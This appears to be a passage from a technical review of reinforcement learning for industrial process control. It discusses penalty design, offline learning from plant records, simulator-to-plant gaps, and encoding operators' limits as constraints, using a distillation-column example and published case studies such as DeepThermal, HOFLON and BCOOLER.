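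A penalty of 5 for each t/h of movement separates the two agents. The alternating agent now loses 40 per decision and scores 440, while the steady one still scores 480. The penalty approximates valve wear, which depends on how far and how often the valve moves. Start-ups need a separate count, because switching a compressor on ten times an hour harms it even if each run is short. In advisory mode, the operator's workload depends on the number of changes, because a change of 0.1 t/h takes about as long to enter as a change of 5 t/h.

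The formula for the movement penalty determines which changes the agent avoids. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) compares a penalty proportional to each change with a logarithmic one, log(1 + change), for heating and cooling equipment. The logarithmic version penalizes large changes less, so it doesn't outweigh the rest of the reward while the agent is still trying settings at random. Other studies square the change. The table applies all three formulas to an 8 t/h increase in steam flow.

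| Charge on each change | One jump of 8 t/h | Eight steps of 1 t/h |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8 | 8 |
| Logarithmic | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Squared | 64 | 8 |

The logarithmic penalty favours a single jump, which may suit a damper but which the column's steam supply cannot follow. The steam can follow the small steps favoured by the squared penalty, but these mean more changes for an operator.

Another approach, used by Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to penalise jerkiness, measured as the third-order change in the control action (the change in its acceleration). A steady ramp from 12 to 20 incurs no penalty except where it starts and stops, whereas alternating between 12 and 20 incurs a large one. This gave the smoothest control on four standard test tasks, with competitive performance. In building heating and ventilation,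 smooth policies cut equipment switching by 60%. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalises the second-order change for similar reasons.

Smoother control can reduce performance. *DAMPER* (2026) reduced oscillation compared with two standard algorithms on all six test tasks, but in several simulated walking and running tasks the smoother agents received less reward. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, increase the movement penalty gradually, so that the agent learns the task before it learns to do it smoothly. They found that this preserved more of the reward and gave smoother actions. Both studies are mainly about robots and similar machines, which respond far faster than a column or a digester.

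A movement charge can also lead an agent to violate a quality limit. Suppose the column's purity penalty is 25, above the threshold of 20, and the feed changes so that purity needs 1 t/h more steam. Adding the steam improves the reward by 5 per decision. If the movement charge is 100 per t/h, the agent needs 20 decisions, or five hours, to recover it. An agent that predicts the feed will change back sooner will leave the product impure.

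### Penalties that are too large

If a weight of 25 is barely enough, an engineer might choose 1,000 to be safe. This would do little harm if the agent could calculate perfectly. With the feed at 90 and the flow varying by 0.3 t/h, such an agent would never need a steam set point above 13.8, which costs only 6 more per decision than 13.5.

Real agents learn by trial and error, and a penalty weight of 1,000 makes that harder. With this weight, the reward at feed 100 and steam 8 is −6,160. The rewards at all the feasible points lie between 200 and 700, so the differences in profit between them are small compared with the penalties. An agent that incurs a few of these penalties early on may settle at feed 60 and steam 12, where it gets a reward of 360 and breaks no limits, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only counted breaches.

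Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, tested a proportional penalty on a simulated reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 K. The reported probability of a violation was 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with a penalty weight of 1. The formula printed for this measure counts whole runs, but a probability of 0.0003 would require more than 3,000 runs, and the plotted comparison has only 50. The figures are therefore more likely shares of time steps, though the penalty clearly reduced violations under either reading.

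The penalised agent also scored 0.016 below the MPC controller that served as the ideal, on a normalised scale, and the study concludes that the agent could run less cautiously. This evidence is weak because the experiment tried only one weight and part of the gap may be due to imperfect learning. In the study's main comparison, the same algorithm on the same type of reactor was already 0.008 below the ideal.

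Sometimes an agent does not learn reliably. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained agents to run three compressors that supply air to a tool factory. Proximal policy optimisation learned quickly, but another algorithm, soft actor-critic, did not converge reliably even after some tuning. They attribute this partly to constraints enforced through penalties and partly to the on-off switching of the compressors. They did not test this by removing the penalties, and soft actor-critic performed well with the stepwise penalties in the wastewater dosing study, so penalties may have contributed but this is unproven.

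A common compromise is to keep the penalty about as large as the profit. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) used weights large enough to discourage violations but of the same order of magnitude as the economic reward. The dosing study used a similar rule to balance water quality against chemical cost. This helps learning but does not reliably prevent violations, since in the column only one of two penalties of the same order of magnitude, 15 and 25, keeps the product pure.

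### Margins and real consequences

An engineer can start the penalty before the plant reaches the limit. At a feed of 90, with the weight still at 25, penalizing steam below 13.8 instead of 13.5 reduces the time short of steam from 80% to 30%. Penalizing steam below 14.1 eliminates the shortfall but costs 12 more per decision than having no margin. The dosing study uses such margins. One of its nitrogen penalties starts at 12 mg/L when the limit is 15, and its bonus for low suspended solids requires less than 5 mg/L when the limit is 10. The study does not report how the agents behave without these margins.

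The penalty can also be based on what a breach costs. If customers reject impure product, the column loses all the income from its feed, and the reward at feed 100 and steam 8 falls from 735 to −160. If they accept it at a discount, the breach is profitable only when the discount is below 14%. The discount may be specified in a sales contract. Breaching a discharge permit has consequences beyond the pollution charge, and plant managers may be unable to put a number on them. Some training methods don't need a cost estimate because they adjust the penalty weight automatically until the limit holds on average.

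Bezold and colleagues took one of their limits from the manufacturer's specification of how many times an hour the fixed-speed compressor may switch on and off. The agent has a switching allowance that refills over time and is penalized only for exceeding it, which is closer to the real constraint than penalizing every start. On one representative day of recorded factory demand, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. Moderate changes in the weights shifted the balance between energy, pressure and switching but left the overall strategy intact. This is encouraging, although a single day provides little evidence about wear.

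As printed, the rest of that reward penalizes energy use, excess switching and pressure above a reference value, but it has no penalty for pressure that is too low. An agent trained on those terms alone would do best by turning the compressors off. The trained agent kept the pressure up, so some other part of the training, perhaps a rule for ending an episode, must have set the lower limit.

Each added term also brings another weight to choose. The reward in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has eight weights, covering power targets, pump speed, equipment degradation, control effort, changes of action and efficiency. Turning on the degradation term also required relaxing some of the tracking weights so that the agent could protect the equipment.

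Ranking the goals removes some of these exchange rates. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), an agent that schedules a university's chillers receives a large negative reward until it has met every hard constraint. Power use counts only after that, and softer terms discourage frequent switching. In the column, a reward of −1,000 for any breach and the ordinary profit otherwise would make every feasible point better than every infeasible one, whatever steam costs. But the agent would get the same −1,000 for a shortfall of 0.1 t/h as for one of 7 t/h, so the reward would not show it which way to move. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) describes the same tension for agents that manage power flows in electricity grids. One way of combining profit and penalty gives more frequent feedback and faster learning,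 while the other puts the limits first.

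## How plant data and simulators hide the limits

An agent can't learn where flooding begins in a column by flooding it a few thousand times, because that would destroy the column. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, rule out using half-trained agents on production plants for reasons of safety and cost. The agent must instead train on the plant's own records, which is called offline reinforcement learning, or on a simulator. Either can leave out the operating conditions where the plant stops working, and then even a well-designed penalty never takes effect.

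### Records from the middle of the feasible set

Good operators stay well inside the limits, and many follow a fixed rule. Suppose the column's operators keep the feed between 70 and 85 t/h and always set the steam to 0.2F. One decision every 15 minutes gives about 35,000 records a year, and neither limit appears in any of them. The product is always pure because purity needs only 0.15F of steam, and the column never floods because F + 4S equals 1.8F, which never exceeds 153.

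Because feed (F) and steam (S) always move together, the records can't separate their effects either. The true profit is 10F − 20S, which becomes 6F when operators follow their rule, S = 0.2F. Any formula aF + bS with a + 0.2b = 6 therefore fits every record equally well.

| Profit formula that fits the records | Settings with the highest predicted profit | Result on the column |
|---|---|---|
| 10F − 20S (the true one) | Feed 100, steam 8 | Impure, 7 t/h short of steam |
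| 6F | Feed 100, any steam | Infeasible unless steam is exactly 15 |
| 5.77F + 1.15S | Feed 100, steam 20 | Floods |
| 30S | Steam 20, any feed | Floods at any feed above 80 |

The third formula has the smallest coefficients, so some common fitting methods choose it when several formulas fit the data equally well. An agent that relies on it proposes a feed of 100 with steam of 20, the same settings the operators' rule gives when extended to full feed. The predicted profit is 600, compared with 510 for the best record, but these settings flood the column. A check before the proposal is sent could still correct it, but only if the check includes the flooding limit.

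Engineers could separate the two effects by raising steam by 1 t/h for a day while holding feed constant. Profit would fall by 20 per decision, which fits only the first formula. The agent would then propose a feed of 100 with steam of 8, because it still has no record of impure product.

*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) notes that a process is in steady state for most of its history, so its records contain little about how it responds to changes. In one of the paper's examples, a model was fitted to data from a period when the pressure at the bottom of a well was about 75 to 80 kgf/cm². For the next 34 days, the pressure was around 85, swinging between 80 and 90, and the steady behaviour of the process was quite different.

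Feedback can even reverse the apparent effect of a setting. Suppose operators give the column 14 t/h of steam when the mixture is easy to separate and 16 t/h when it is difficult, and the product is still slightly less pure on difficult days. The records then associate more steam with lower purity, and an agent without a measurement of the mixture would conclude that steam lowers purity. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) warns of such sign changes in data from plants under feedback control, giving a distillation column as an example. A learned model's predictions can also fail to depend on the settings at all, as happened at a cooling plant described in the next section.

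Collecting more of the same data doesn't help much. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) found that the uninformative stretches in a single very large record outweigh the informative ones, and it built a gas turbine model from several selected records instead. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data logged under the old controllers were poorly suited to designing new ones. It adds that experiments to get better data make control worse while they last.

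### Why the agent picks out the errors

An offline agent usually learns to estimate the value of each setting in each state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect after choosing that setting. The estimates are least reliable where there are few records. This matters more because the agent chooses the setting with the highest estimate rather than choosing at random.

Suppose the agent compares 20 settings, each with a true value of 500. Ten appear often in the records, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The other ten never appear, and their errors have a standard deviation of 50. Every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest estimate will average about 508 in the first group and about 577 in the second. The agent will therefore nearly always choose an untried setting and overestimate its value by about 77. If that setting also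 floods the column, the shortfall will be much larger.

Many algorithms also feed this error back into training. They revise the estimated value Q of taking action a in state s towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there, recorded or not. Durkin and colleagues explain that this produces gross overestimates, which the policy then exploits. With γ at 0.95, an overestimate of 77 at every later decision adds up to nearly 1,500. An agent learning on the plant would eventually try the overrated setting and find out, but an offline agent never does.

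### The standard remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the operators' recorded actions and ignores the reward. Other methods use the reward but keep the policy close to past behaviour. Conservative Q-learning gives untried settings low value estimates, which makes the policy less likely to choose them. Implicit Q-learning never estimates the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turned out in each state and trains the policy to favour them.

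A third approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The agent maximises μ − κσ, where μ is the estimated value, σ is the standard deviation of its error, and a larger κ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the column agent estimates a value of 510 ± 5 for the best recorded setting and 600 ± 40 for feed 100 with steam 20. With κ = 1, the scores are 505 and 560, so the agent chooses the second setting and floods the column. With κ = 3, the scores are 495 and 480, so it chooses the best recorded setting.

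This caution also excludes good settings. A feed of 90 with steam of 14 meets both limits and would earn 620, but nobody has tried it either. The formula with the smallest coefficients predicts 535 there, and with the same uncertainty of 40, its score at κ = 3 is 415. The agent therefore chooses the setting that earns 510. That is more than the operators' average, which is 465 if their feeds are evenly spread, but the whole gain comes from running at the top of their usual feed range. If another part of the plant determines the feed, an agent that follows the operators' rule earns no more than they do.

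Staying near the data doesn't guarantee feasibility either, because the data reflect what the plant could do when they were recorded. If fouling later lowers the flooding limit to 150, the best recorded setting, feed 85 with steam 17, reaches 153 and floods.

Offline agents can also miss their targets by a small, steady amount. Durkin and colleagues found such offsets in tests on a simulated polymer reactor, along with weaker performance close to the set points.

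### DeepThermal in coal-fired power stations

In *DeepThermal*, an early industrial application, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to stay close to the data while still allowing some improvement. They trained agents to improve combustion in coal-fired power units and deployed the system at four large plants in China. They used one to two years of operating data from more than 800 sensors, leaving out older data because the equipment had changed and deteriorated. After merging similar signals, they had 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, recorded every 20 to 30 seconds, which gave one to two million records.

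DeepThermal first learns a simulator from these records. The simulator is a neural network arranged like the plant, with coal grinding feeding into burning and burning into steam circulation. The agent trains on a mixture of real and simulated data, and two filters judge the simulated part:

- The first filter adds small random changes to the inputs and measures how much the simulator's prediction moves. If it moves too much, the filter discards that simulated step.
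- The second estimates how common the combination of state and action is in the real data. Rare combinations stay in the training set with a reduced reward, and the reduction grows with rarity.

DeepThermal's filters distinguish between a shortage of records and an unreliable simulator. A simulator can be reliable in a region with few records if the pattern there is simple, so DeepThermal doesn't discard all unfamiliar data. Zhan and colleagues also train a separate estimate of safety costs, covering power demand, internal pressure and temperature, and keep the expected total below a threshold. The threshold applies to a weighted total, so it doesn't ensure that each limit is met at every moment.

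In the field tests, operators adjusted the unit according to the agent's recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours. At the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency rose from its starting values by up to 0.52% at a load of 270 MW, 0.31% at 290 MW and 0.48% at 310 MW, while nitrogen oxides stayed relatively stable. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half a per cent gain in efficiency on a 600 MW unit saves over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

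The tests are good evidence that operators could follow the recommendations for an hour or so, but weaker evidence for the savings. The percentages are the highest gains during each test, and no similar unit ran without the agent for comparison, so a change in the coal could account for part of them. The paper also doesn't report how many recommendations operators changed or refused, which would have shown how often the filters let an infeasible proposal through.

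The simulator's accuracy is also hard to judge. For DeepThermal's network, the reported mean absolute error is larger than the root-mean-square error, which is impossible if both describe the same predictions in the same units. Even correct figures would mainly measure accuracy at settings that operators had used.

Later results suggest that offline training can produce larger savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study that reported 14 to 21% energy savings in a production data centre.

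### HOFLON and the polymer reactor

Start-ups and changes of product grade give an offline agent more to improve, because operators do them by hand and with varying success. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, designed a method for them that learns from past runs and then solves a small optimisation problem at each decision:

maximise Q̂(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a₋₁‖²

Q̂ is the estimated value, φ measures how unfamiliar the combination of state and action is, and the last term penalizes moving away from the previous action a₋₁. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms. HOFLON computes Q̂ by fitting an ensemble of decision trees to the rewards that actually followed each recorded action, which avoids the maximization step that inflates value estimates during training. It gets φ from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild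 it. The autoencoder usually rebuilds combinations unlike the training data poorly, and φ is the size of the error.

The first test was a simulated reactor start-up. The controller sets the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. It has to bring the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ while keeping the reactor near 350 K, and the reaction gives off enough heat to run away. The training data came from 100 simulated start-ups under ordinary controllers with randomly chosen tunings. HOFLON's average total reward was 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the historical runs.

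The second test was a grade change on a simulated paper machine, from 64 to 102 g/m² and from 7% to 17% ash. HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than the historical controllers but tracked paper weight worse. The total rewards reported for this test and the reactor test are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The figures probably belong to the reactor, because a follow-up study on the same reactor gives similar values.

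That follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens without a penalty for unfamiliar actions. The controller could choose any coolant temperature from 280 to 400 K, but all 100 recorded start-ups stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of the allowed range. Chan and colleagues tested HOFLON's trees and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies both μ and σ. They ran each version 15 times.

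| Value model | Penalty for unfamiliar actions | Failed start-ups | Lowest total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | −2,782 |
| Decision trees | HOFLON's autoencoder | 0 of 15 | 12,411 |
| Gaussian process | None | 13 of 15 | −261,752 |
| Gaussian process | 3σ | 0 of 15 | 13,398 |

In the 13 failures, the controller raised the coolant to 400 K after about 10 hours, and the reactor ran away to more than 550 K. For conditions far from its data, the model predicts the average recorded value. It therefore gave 400 K coolant an average value, and the controller chose that temperature whenever the model rated the familiar ones lower. The model had earlier passed an ordinary accuracy test, explaining about 98% of the variation in value on five start-ups kept out of training.

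HOFLON's own penalty unexpectedly worked by breaking ties between actions. In a typical state, it varied by 0.024 across all possible actions, while the estimated value varied by 247, so it could hardly outweigh a wrong estimate. But decision trees give many neighbouring actions exactly the same value, and the penalty was enough to decide between them. When Chan and colleagues added the penalty to a version of the Gaussian process without the σ term, all 15 runs ended in thermal runaway.

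The 3σ penalty sacrificed little reward here. With it, the median total reward was 13,464, above the best historical run at 12,327. This suggests that a cautious agent can still exceed its operators' results, because it can combine good moves from different runs. But the benchmark made improvement easy. The random tunings set the historical controllers' gains to between 30% and 100% of their base values, so many of the runs were probably sluggish. Chan and colleagues simulated all the runs from one starting condition and chose κ = 3 using the same three noise sequences on which they report the results.

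A simple limit on the controller's actions would also have prevented the worst proposals. The HOFLON paper's table of reactor limits gives a coolant temperature range of 300 to 355 K, but the controller could choose from 280 to 400 K. Enforcing the table's range would have ruled out proposals of 400 K.

### What a simulator leaves out

An agent can flood a column repeatedly in a simulator, but only if the simulator models flooding. Training searches for the settings that score highest in the simulator, and some of these score high only because the simulator is wrong.

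Valves are a common source of error. *A Bird's Eye View* includes a valve whose steady output depends on whether the input is rising or falling, so the same command can give two different flows. The control system adds its own logic, such as minimum running times and start-up sequences, which may override the agent's requests. Interlocks matter even more, because an agent trained without the 1.35 bar pressure interlock in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant could learn to pass through 1.4 bar on the way to a profitable setting. A real column with that interlock would shut down on the first attempt.

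Delays and drifting sensors cause less obvious failures. If the simulator shows purity immediately, an agent can learn to cut steam until purity drops and then add a little back. On a plant where laboratory results take two hours, the same policy makes two hours of impure product. At a feed of 96, the column needs 14.4 t/h of steam. If the meter reads 0.4 t/h too high, it will show 14.6 when the true flow is 14.2, so the column will be 0.2 t/h short while appearing to have enough. When fouling lowers the plant's real limit on F + 4S, a simulator that assumes clean trays still allows values up to 160.

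*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, traces the gap between simulator and machine to two causes. The simulator gets some of the physics wrong, and the machine drifts while the simulator stays the same. Better modelling reduces the physics errors, but it doesn't help with drift unless someone keeps updating the simulator.

### A factory heating system, simulated and real

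Few studies run the same learned controller in both a simulator and a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did, at a research factory in Darmstadt. Two engines that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler and a storage tank supply hot water at 70 °C when the factory is in production and at 55 °C otherwise. Every three minutes, the learned controller turns each engine and the boiler off or sets them to one of two set points, and charges, discharges or idles the tank. If the temperature in a separate buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the factory's rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

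The team built the simulator carefully, modelling both the equipment and the local control logic, and calibrated it with plant data. Over two days of validation, its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the fit was compensating for errors in the model or the measurements.

| Measure | Simulated, 90 days: rules | Simulated, 90 days: agent | Real, 3 days: rules | Real, 3 days: agent |
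|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean engine running time (h, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the agent cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature than the rules did. On the real system, it ran stably but cost about 4% more than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large.

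Lademann and colleagues warn that the real runs are not strictly comparable. They controlled the heat demand and the factory's electricity use, but they could not give both controllers the same starting temperatures, and a tank that starts hot makes the first hours cheaper. The total rewards are therefore a less reliable comparison than the other measures, which they scaled to allow for differences in starting state and duration. Three days is also a short test. Even the unchanged rules were 5 percentage points more efficient on the real system than in simulation, a bigger difference than any between the two controllers in the same setting. I would trust the temperature result most, because the agent's shortfall grew on the real system while the rules' shortfall stayed the same.

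Simulator errors don't explain all of the agent's behavior. In both settings, it left the second engine off and kept switching the tank between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. They plan to try an offline agent, which might avoid some of the simulator's errors. They also tested MPC on the heating system and released the results in Lademann, Clement and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2026), so others can check whether a controller with explicit limits transfers better.

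### Randomised parameters and recalibration

Engineers can train an agent on many versions of the simulator instead of one, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for uncertain parameters, such as valve response or heat transfer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as simulating a range of conditions wide enough to include the real ones.

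Suppose the column's flooding limit is drawn uniformly between 140 and 160 in each episode, and the agent can't observe it. If the agent gets no reward when the column floods, its best choice is a feed of 87.5 with steam of 13.1, which keeps the column just below 140. This earns about 612 in every episode, 88 less than the 700 earned by an agent that could observe that the trays were clean.

The randomised agent learns to avoid flooding only if its reward penalises flooding enough. If the penalty is a fixed 50 and the reward still counts income from the feed when the column floods, the best choice is a feed of 100 with steam of 15, and the column floods in almost every episode.

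Randomisation can also reduce accuracy under normal conditions. In tests on a small robot, *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) found that randomisation alone increased the mismatch around the standard parameters, because training gave too much weight to easy cases. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), the known mathematical bounds on the loss from simulator to reality require a finite list of actions, whereas a steam flow can take any value in its range.

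*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) is more optimistic and credits randomisation with reducing every kind of gap. That may hold for errors that a parameter can represent. But a simulator that omits the pressure interlock has no interlock setting to vary, so the agent will never encounter an interlock shutdown, however many versions of the simulator it trains on.

Recalibration adjusts the simulator's parameters until it matches recent measurements. It can follow slow changes such as fouling, but it needs data in which the parameter has a visible effect. Control loops make such data harder to get. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which engineers could determine two parameters uniquely with the controller off. With the controller on, they also needed further information about the controller or a way to disturb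 other inputs.

The column's records have the same weakness. F + 4S never rose above 153 in them, and the column never flooded, so a simulator with a flooding limit of 154 fits the year's data as well as one with a limit of 180. Only the simulator with the limit of 180 would let the agent train at feed 100 and steam 20 without flooding. Recalibrating on the same records can't show which limit is right, so the limit has to come from the design calculations or from the people who run the column.

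## Turning operators' limits into constraints: two commercial cooling plants

Plant operators know limits that the plant's records never show, but an agent can use these limits only after someone writes them down as exact conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this work in unusual detail. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, tested an agent named BCOOLER on two live cooling plants. One cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other serves a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The test at one site ran from July to November 2021.

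### Twelve settings every five minutes

A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water. Pumps send the cold water through the buildings, where it absorbs heat from the air. A second water loop carries the heat from the chillers to outdoor cooling towers, which release it mainly by evaporation. Before the tests, a rule-based controller decided which machines ran and gave them their set points. BCOOLER took over those decisions, and the lower-level control loops stayed in place.

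| What the agent set at one of the sites | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40 to 52 °F |
| Number of chillers running | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Water flow between chillers and towers | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of pumps in each of the two water loops | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5 to 20 psi |
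| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |

Every five minutes the agent read 50 measurements and chose values for these twelve settings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, which on its own would be highest with everything switched off. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from the people concerned, so they left the limits out of the reward and imposed them as 59 action constraints and 24 outcome constraints.

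### Limits that nobody had written down

Facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a limit, but listing every limit in advance was much harder, and nobody had ever asked them to do it with mathematical precision. The problem had probably gone unnoticed because the old controller made much the same choices every day and seldom came near an unlisted limit. An agent that searches for the cheapest combination of twelve settings will propose combinations that break limits missing from the list.

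The team wrote the limits for each plant as inequalities in a configuration file. An action constraint could be as simple as a₁ ≤ 42, where a₁ is one chiller's temperature set point. A typical outcome constraint capped the highest reading of one sensor over the coming minutes, for example at 45 °F. The agent's settings had to be able to affect that sensor's reading, but the cap could depend on other measurements. The file also gave a step size for each continuous setting, because the equipment can't hold arbitrarily fine values.

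Some limits were complicated. One had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a temperature and the other symbols are measurements or values chosen by the manager. Invented numbers make it easier to read. Let o₁ be the outdoor temperature, l₂ = 50, h₂ = 80, l₁ = 50, h₁ = 42 and h₃ = 50. On a day of 80 °F or more, the water may be no warmer than 45 °F. At 65 °F outdoors the cap is 49 °F, and below about 61 °F it stays at 50 °F. A manager might express all of this as "colder water on hot days".

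Luo and colleagues also found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. For example, a maximum of 45, meant in Fahrenheit, would never stop anything if the sensor reported in Celsius, because a temperature at the limit would read as about 7.

Whoever writes the file also has to decide which quantity to limit. At one plant, the temperature in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the pipe's sensor, so when a chiller was set to 45, the pipe's sensor read 43. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47. An action constraint of 45 on the chiller's set point would have blocked this and wasted energy. The outcome constraint on the pipe temperature allowed it, but made the agent depend on the mismatch between the sensors. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a set point of 47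 would deliver water 2 °F over the limit until the model adjusted.

Operators can judge a situation on sight, so they can also supply missing limits by rejecting proposals. Phaidra, whose founders came from DeepMind's energy team according to Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls*, tried this at a Merck vaccine and medicine factory. In Phaidra's account, *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), an agent sent set points to staff at one chiller plant for a month in 2021. The staff entered them by hand and gave feedback on those they did not use, which Phaidra used to improve the agent. The company reports energy savings of 16.2% but not how many proposals the staff rejected.

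A rejection carries less information than a written limit. If the column's operator refuses a feed of 98 because a pump vibrates, the pump's limit could be 97 or 90. The operator also comments only on settings that the agent has already proposed.

### From 100,000 candidates to one proposal

BCOOLER's algorithm resembles the one that Google used to cool its data centres, but a commercial building has more chillers to coordinate and a cooling load that changes with the number of people inside. At each decision it goes through four steps:

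1. It generates combinations of settings around the current ones, with many small changes and a few large ones. It works through the settings one at a time and drops values that break an action constraint before moving on. Four values for each continuous setting would give about ten million combinations without the constraints. With them, about 100,000 remain, and the agent thins out any larger number at random.
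2. Ten neural networks predict the average power use for each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each constrained measurement. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty.
3. The agent discards every combination that fails μ + ασ ≤ u for any outcome constraint. Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α was 1.
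4. Of the rest, it picks the combination with the lowest predicted power use, again after adding one standard deviation. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, favouring combinations whose power use is uncertain but might be low.

Three invented candidates show the effect, with a limit of 45 °F on the water temperature.

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | With margin | Predicted power (kW) | With margin |
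|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 310 ± 5 | 315 |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | 290 ± 5 | 295 |
| C | 43.8 ± 0.4 | 44.2 | 300 ± 20 | 320 |

Candidate B would use the least power, but the agent discards it because the temperature could exceed 45. It then chooses A. When exploring, it would be more likely to try C, which might use as little as 280 kW.

The agent evaluates only combinations that satisfy the action constraints, but it has to predict their outcomes, and a margin of one standard deviation is small. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and σ measures their spread correctly, a candidate that barely passes an outcome limit still has a 16% chance of breaking it. The ten networks also learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake, which would not show up as disagreement between them.

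The plant's own control system checked each proposal again and could change it. BCOOLER also returned control to the rule-based controller whenever it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or had no candidates left. Either company could also switch it off, and it resumed only when someone at Trane turned it back on by hand.

### When the limits leave nothing to choose

In some rounds, the filtering removed every candidate. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicts between limits, in some cases among the action constraints alone, but they do not report how often it happened.

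Sensible limits can combine in this way on the column too. Suppose a manager remembers impure product at high feed and adds a rule that steam must be at least 17 t/h whenever the feed is 95 t/h or more. At a feed of 95 t/h, the column floods above 16.25 t/h of steam, and at higher feeds it floods with even less, so no setting with a feed of 95 t/h or more is feasible. If a customer's order then requires at least 95 t/h, the agent has no feasible setting to propose.

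Without such an order, no one would notice the mistake, because the agent would have plenty of candidates at every step and nothing in its log would point to the new rule. The agent would run just below a feed of 95 with about 14.25 t/h of steam and earn about 665 per decision instead of 700.

Luo and colleagues found losses of this kind by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The team then worked with Trane to relax the limits. Some outcome limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

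Any plant with records can easily test a new list of limits by checking past decisions against it. Suppose the column's manager adds a steam limit of 16 t/h. The operators usually use 0.2 t of steam per tonne of feed, which exceeds the limit at feeds above 80 t/h. If their feeds are evenly spread from 70 to 85 t/h, a third of the records break the limit, and somebody should check whether it is real. It may be, since the operators may have been ignoring it for years. This test can't check the rule for feeds of 95 t/h and above, because the records stop at 85 t/h.

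### The model that ignored the settings

The filter in step 3 works only if the predictions change with the settings, and in early versions of BCOOLER they often didn't. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had the same value throughout the records, and the networks learned to predict energy and temperatures from the other measurements alone. These predictions were accurate on the old controller's data but useless for choosing settings, because a network that ignores the settings predicts the same water temperature for every candidate. The filter would then pass all 100,000 candidates or none of them.

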